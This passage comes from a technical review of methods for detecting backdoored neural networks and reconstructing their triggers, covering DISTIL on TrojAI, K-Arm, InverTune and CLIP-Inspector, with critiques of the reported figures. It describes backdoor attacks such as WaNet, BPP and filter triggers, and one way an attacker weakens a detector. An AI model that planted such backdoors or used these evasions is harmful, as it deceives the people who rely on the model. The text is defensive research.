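| Input-aware | Makes a separate trigger for each image | 58.1% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 93.2% |
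| Label-consistent | Adds a trigger to images that keep their true labels | 62.8% | 67.5% | 90.5% | 81.2% | 89.5% |
| WaNet | Bends the whole image slightly | 63.7% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 80.0% | 84.4% |

Across CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, DISTIL scored highest in 25 of 33 combinations of attack and dataset. BTI-DBF did better against the label-consistent attack on all three datasets and against WaNet on two. The "up to 7.1%" higher accuracy cited in the abstract is actually DISTIL's average lead over BTI-DBF in percentage points, and its lead in some rows is much larger.

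These comparisons come from the DISTIL paper itself, and rival methods often score higher in other papers. The UNICORN paper reported 92.5% accuracy against WaNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.3% here. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on ten backdoored and ten clean CIFAR-10 networks for each attack. Neural Cleanse scored 85% against input-aware triggers in that test and 58.1% in the DISTIL comparison. Twenty networks are too few for a precise figure, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap, so the implementation or the networks probably differed.

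The BackdoorBench comparison also leaves out FeatureRE. In the 2026 tests, FeatureRE classified every network correctly for patches and input-aware triggers but missed all ten backdoors that used the SIG wave pattern.

Identifying the target class is harder than detecting a backdoor. On traffic signs, DISTIL identified the correct target class in 65% to 85% of backdoored networks, depending on the attack, compared with 20% to 65% for Neural Cleanse. No other method did better than DISTIL on any attack.

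### TrojAI classifiers and object detectors

K-Arm was the strongest competing method on the TrojAI models. It switches between classes as it searches for small triggers, and is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

| Round | Models and triggers | K-Arm | TRODO | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
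| 0 | Trial round with five classes | 91.3% | 86.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| 1 | Polygons | 90.0% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| 2 | Polygons and filters, up to 25 classes | 76.4% | 78.1% | 68.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | As round 2, with adversarial training | 82.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| 4 | Up to two triggers, some tied to a place or colour | 79.3% | 82.8% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| 11 | Up to four triggers and 130 classes | 61.7% | 61.3% | 54.3% | 80.4% |

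K-Arm's lead in the first two rounds makes sense, because a search for small patches suits polygon triggers. K-Arm also averages 83.8% over the first five rounds in the table, compared with 81.7% for DISTIL. DISTIL's overall advantage therefore depends on round 11, where the other methods did little better than guessing.

Mirzaei and colleagues chose DISTIL's settings on TrojAI's training models. With fixed settings, its accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.1 points, and it would have led only in round 11. It is unclear whether the rival methods were tuned similarly.

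It is also not entirely clear what the numbers measure. *DISTIL* reports them as accuracy in the main paper but as areas under the ROC curve in the supplement. If they are areas under the curve, DISTIL's values of 0.78 to 0.85 are below the 0.86 to 0.93 that the best inversion-based detectors reached in the TrojAI competition, though those detectors were not necessarily tested on the same models.

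DISTIL can also inspect object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and label it. For these, the search also aims to move the box centres towards a randomly chosen corner, and the score adds the average movement of the boxes to the change in class. DISTIL classified 63.7% of detectors correctly, while eleven rival methods scored between 37.0% and 54.3%. Most of them were designed for classifiers and did no better than random guessing, so they are weak baselines.

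The best of the eleven was THTP, evidently the method that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls TopoTrigger. It favours triggers made of few connected pieces and runs several times to collect different candidates.

### What the diffusion model and the noise contribute

Zhu and colleagues credited GangSweep's generator with keeping triggers close to real images, but did not run the same search without it. Mirzaei and colleagues ran such a comparison for DISTIL and also tested its other parts. The table gives the range of results across the six TrojAI rounds.

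| Change to DISTIL | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Optimise pixels directly, without a diffusion model | −10.0 to −26.5 |
| Leave out the added noise | −1.2 to −4.0 |
| Use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet | −0.2 to −3.6 |
| Use a diffusion model trained on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs | −3.3 to −8.7 |
| Let clean images guide the search | +0.7 to +3.5 |

The pixel search also used clean images for guidance, so the first row compares it with the version of DISTIL that used them. The diffusion model made by far the largest difference, especially in rounds 4 and 11. The added noise helped much less. The noise had its smallest effect in round 0, where the 1.2-point difference is no larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs. It had its largest effect in round 3, where the networks had been adversarially trained.

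These results show that a diffusion model improves detection, though perhaps not only by keeping the search among realistic images. For clean networks, DISTIL's candidate triggers look like unstructured noise, so steering can evidently push the diffusion model away from realistic images. The noisy patterns may fail simply because they don't transfer to real photographs, which is what the score measures.

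Mirzaei and colleagues say that the triggers DISTIL reconstructs from backdoored networks closely match the real ones. They support this with pictures but report no similarity scores or tests with people, so they have not yet shown that DISTIL can help someone recognise an unknown trigger.

### Style triggers

Like DeepInspect, DISTIL adds the same values $\delta$ to every photograph, so it can only approximate a colour filter. For example, the sepia formula given earlier lowers the blue value of a bluish pixel (0.20, 0.40, 0.60) by 0.26 but raises the blue value of a reddish one (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) by 0.20. No single $\delta$ can make both changes if the two pixels are at the same position in different photographs.

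This rules out an exact reconstruction, but detection is still possible because the network may also respond to some fixed pattern. The WaNet results suggest this. WaNet moves pixels by small distances, so the change in each pixel's value depends on the picture, yet DISTIL classified more than 80% of these networks correctly on all three datasets.

BPP is the closest of the eleven attacks to a colour filter, because it moves each colour value to the nearest permitted level. DISTIL's accuracy against it was between 83.7% and 88.7%. In the more informative repair experiments, Mirzaei and colleagues retrained networks on 1% of the clean training data and on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed triggers. The BPP attack then succeeded 97.6% of the time with triggers from Neural Cleanse, 81.0% with UNICORN's, 12.4% with BTI-DBF's and 9.0% with DISTIL's. Retraining alone can't explain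 these differences, so DISTIL's fixed pattern must have had something important in common with the colour change. The repair also lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.8% to 88.4%.

BPP's changes are nearly invisible, however, unlike those of a strong photo filter. The supplement to *DISTIL* describes a more relevant attack, called Color, which shifts an image's hue and saturation, but the tables contain no results for it.

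The TrojAI rounds include photo filters, but Mirzaei and colleagues don't report results for them separately. In round 3, half of the models had backdoors and half of those used filters, so a detector that missed every filter backdoor and made no other mistakes would be about 75% accurate. If DISTIL's 78.4% is an accuracy, DISTIL must have caught at least one in seven of the filter backdoors, and it may have caught most of them. By the same reasoning, K-Arm, with 82.0%, must have caught some too, although it searches for patches. Zhang and colleagues found that some TrojAI networks with a filter trigger also responded to polygons, which would explain how K-Arm caught them.

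DISTIL might be adaptable to style triggers. When clean images guide the search, the classifier receives each image with the candidate trigger already applied, so a diffusion model could replace the GAN in the combination of GAN and style transfer suggested earlier. The search would be slower because gradients would have to pass through the style-transfer network at each of the 50 steps. Mirzaei and colleagues did not try this.

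### Inversion for CLIP models

CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a mushroom". Users can write new phrases at any time, so CLIP has no fixed list of target classes to search.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, find the target class by using an adversarial perturbation, the very thing that causes false alarms elsewhere. They compute one perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without aiming at any class. They then pick the class whose share of the predictions grows most:

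$$y_t = \arg\max_y \big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

In a model with "mushroom" as its target, that share rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The backdoor apparently made the target class the easiest to reach.

InverTune then reconstructs a trigger as a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. The loss rewards a match between the triggered image and the target phrase, and penalises a large mask, visible changes and large shifts in CLIP's representation of the image. In tests with six attacks, the reconstructed triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images. Finally, InverTune finds the neurons that respond most to the trigger and retrains them to respond to triggered images as they do to clean ones.

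On ImageNet, this lowered the attacks' success rates from between 80% and 98% to at most about 1%. The average reduction over all six attacks was 89.88 points. The abstract gives the average as 97.87, but that is the result for the strongest attack alone. InverTune needs 50,000 clean images, although the final retraining uses only 64.

Sun, Li and colleagues also tried retraining with the original perturbation instead of the reconstructed trigger. The attacks still worked on 53% of images on average, compared with about 0.1% after retraining with the reconstructed trigger. The perturbation revealed the target class but evidently worked differently from the backdoor. Few other papers on trigger inversion include this control.

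Jindal, Anand and colleagues designed *CLIP-Inspector* for a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to the company's own classes. They study prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's image and text networks unchanged. The provider trains only a small extra network that adjusts the text phrases for each image, and can hide a backdoor in it. Because the image network is unchanged, detectors that look for unusual image representations have little to find.

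For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a change to the whole image that moves 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled pictures into that class. No pixel value may change by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255. A change this small rarely works for a clean class. In tests with one attack, the reconstructed changes worked on 91% of images for the target class and about 5% for others. The method combines each class's success rate with its loss during the search and flags the model if one class stands out.

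Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 40 backdoored and 10 clean models. It classified 47 of the 50 correctly, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. It raised one false alarm, but ten clean models are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate. An attacker can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore near copies. This lowered the success of the reconstructed triggers by about 20%, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors, and the attacker's own trigger became 30% to 40% less effective.

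The limit of 4 levels suits invisible triggers, and one of the four attacks has the same limit. CLIP-Inspector also found the right target class in eight of ten models backdoored with WaNet, which has no such limit. A sepia filter can change a colour value by more than 60 levels, so the method could detect it only if the model also responded to a much fainter change. Neither paper on CLIP tests photo filters or style transfer.
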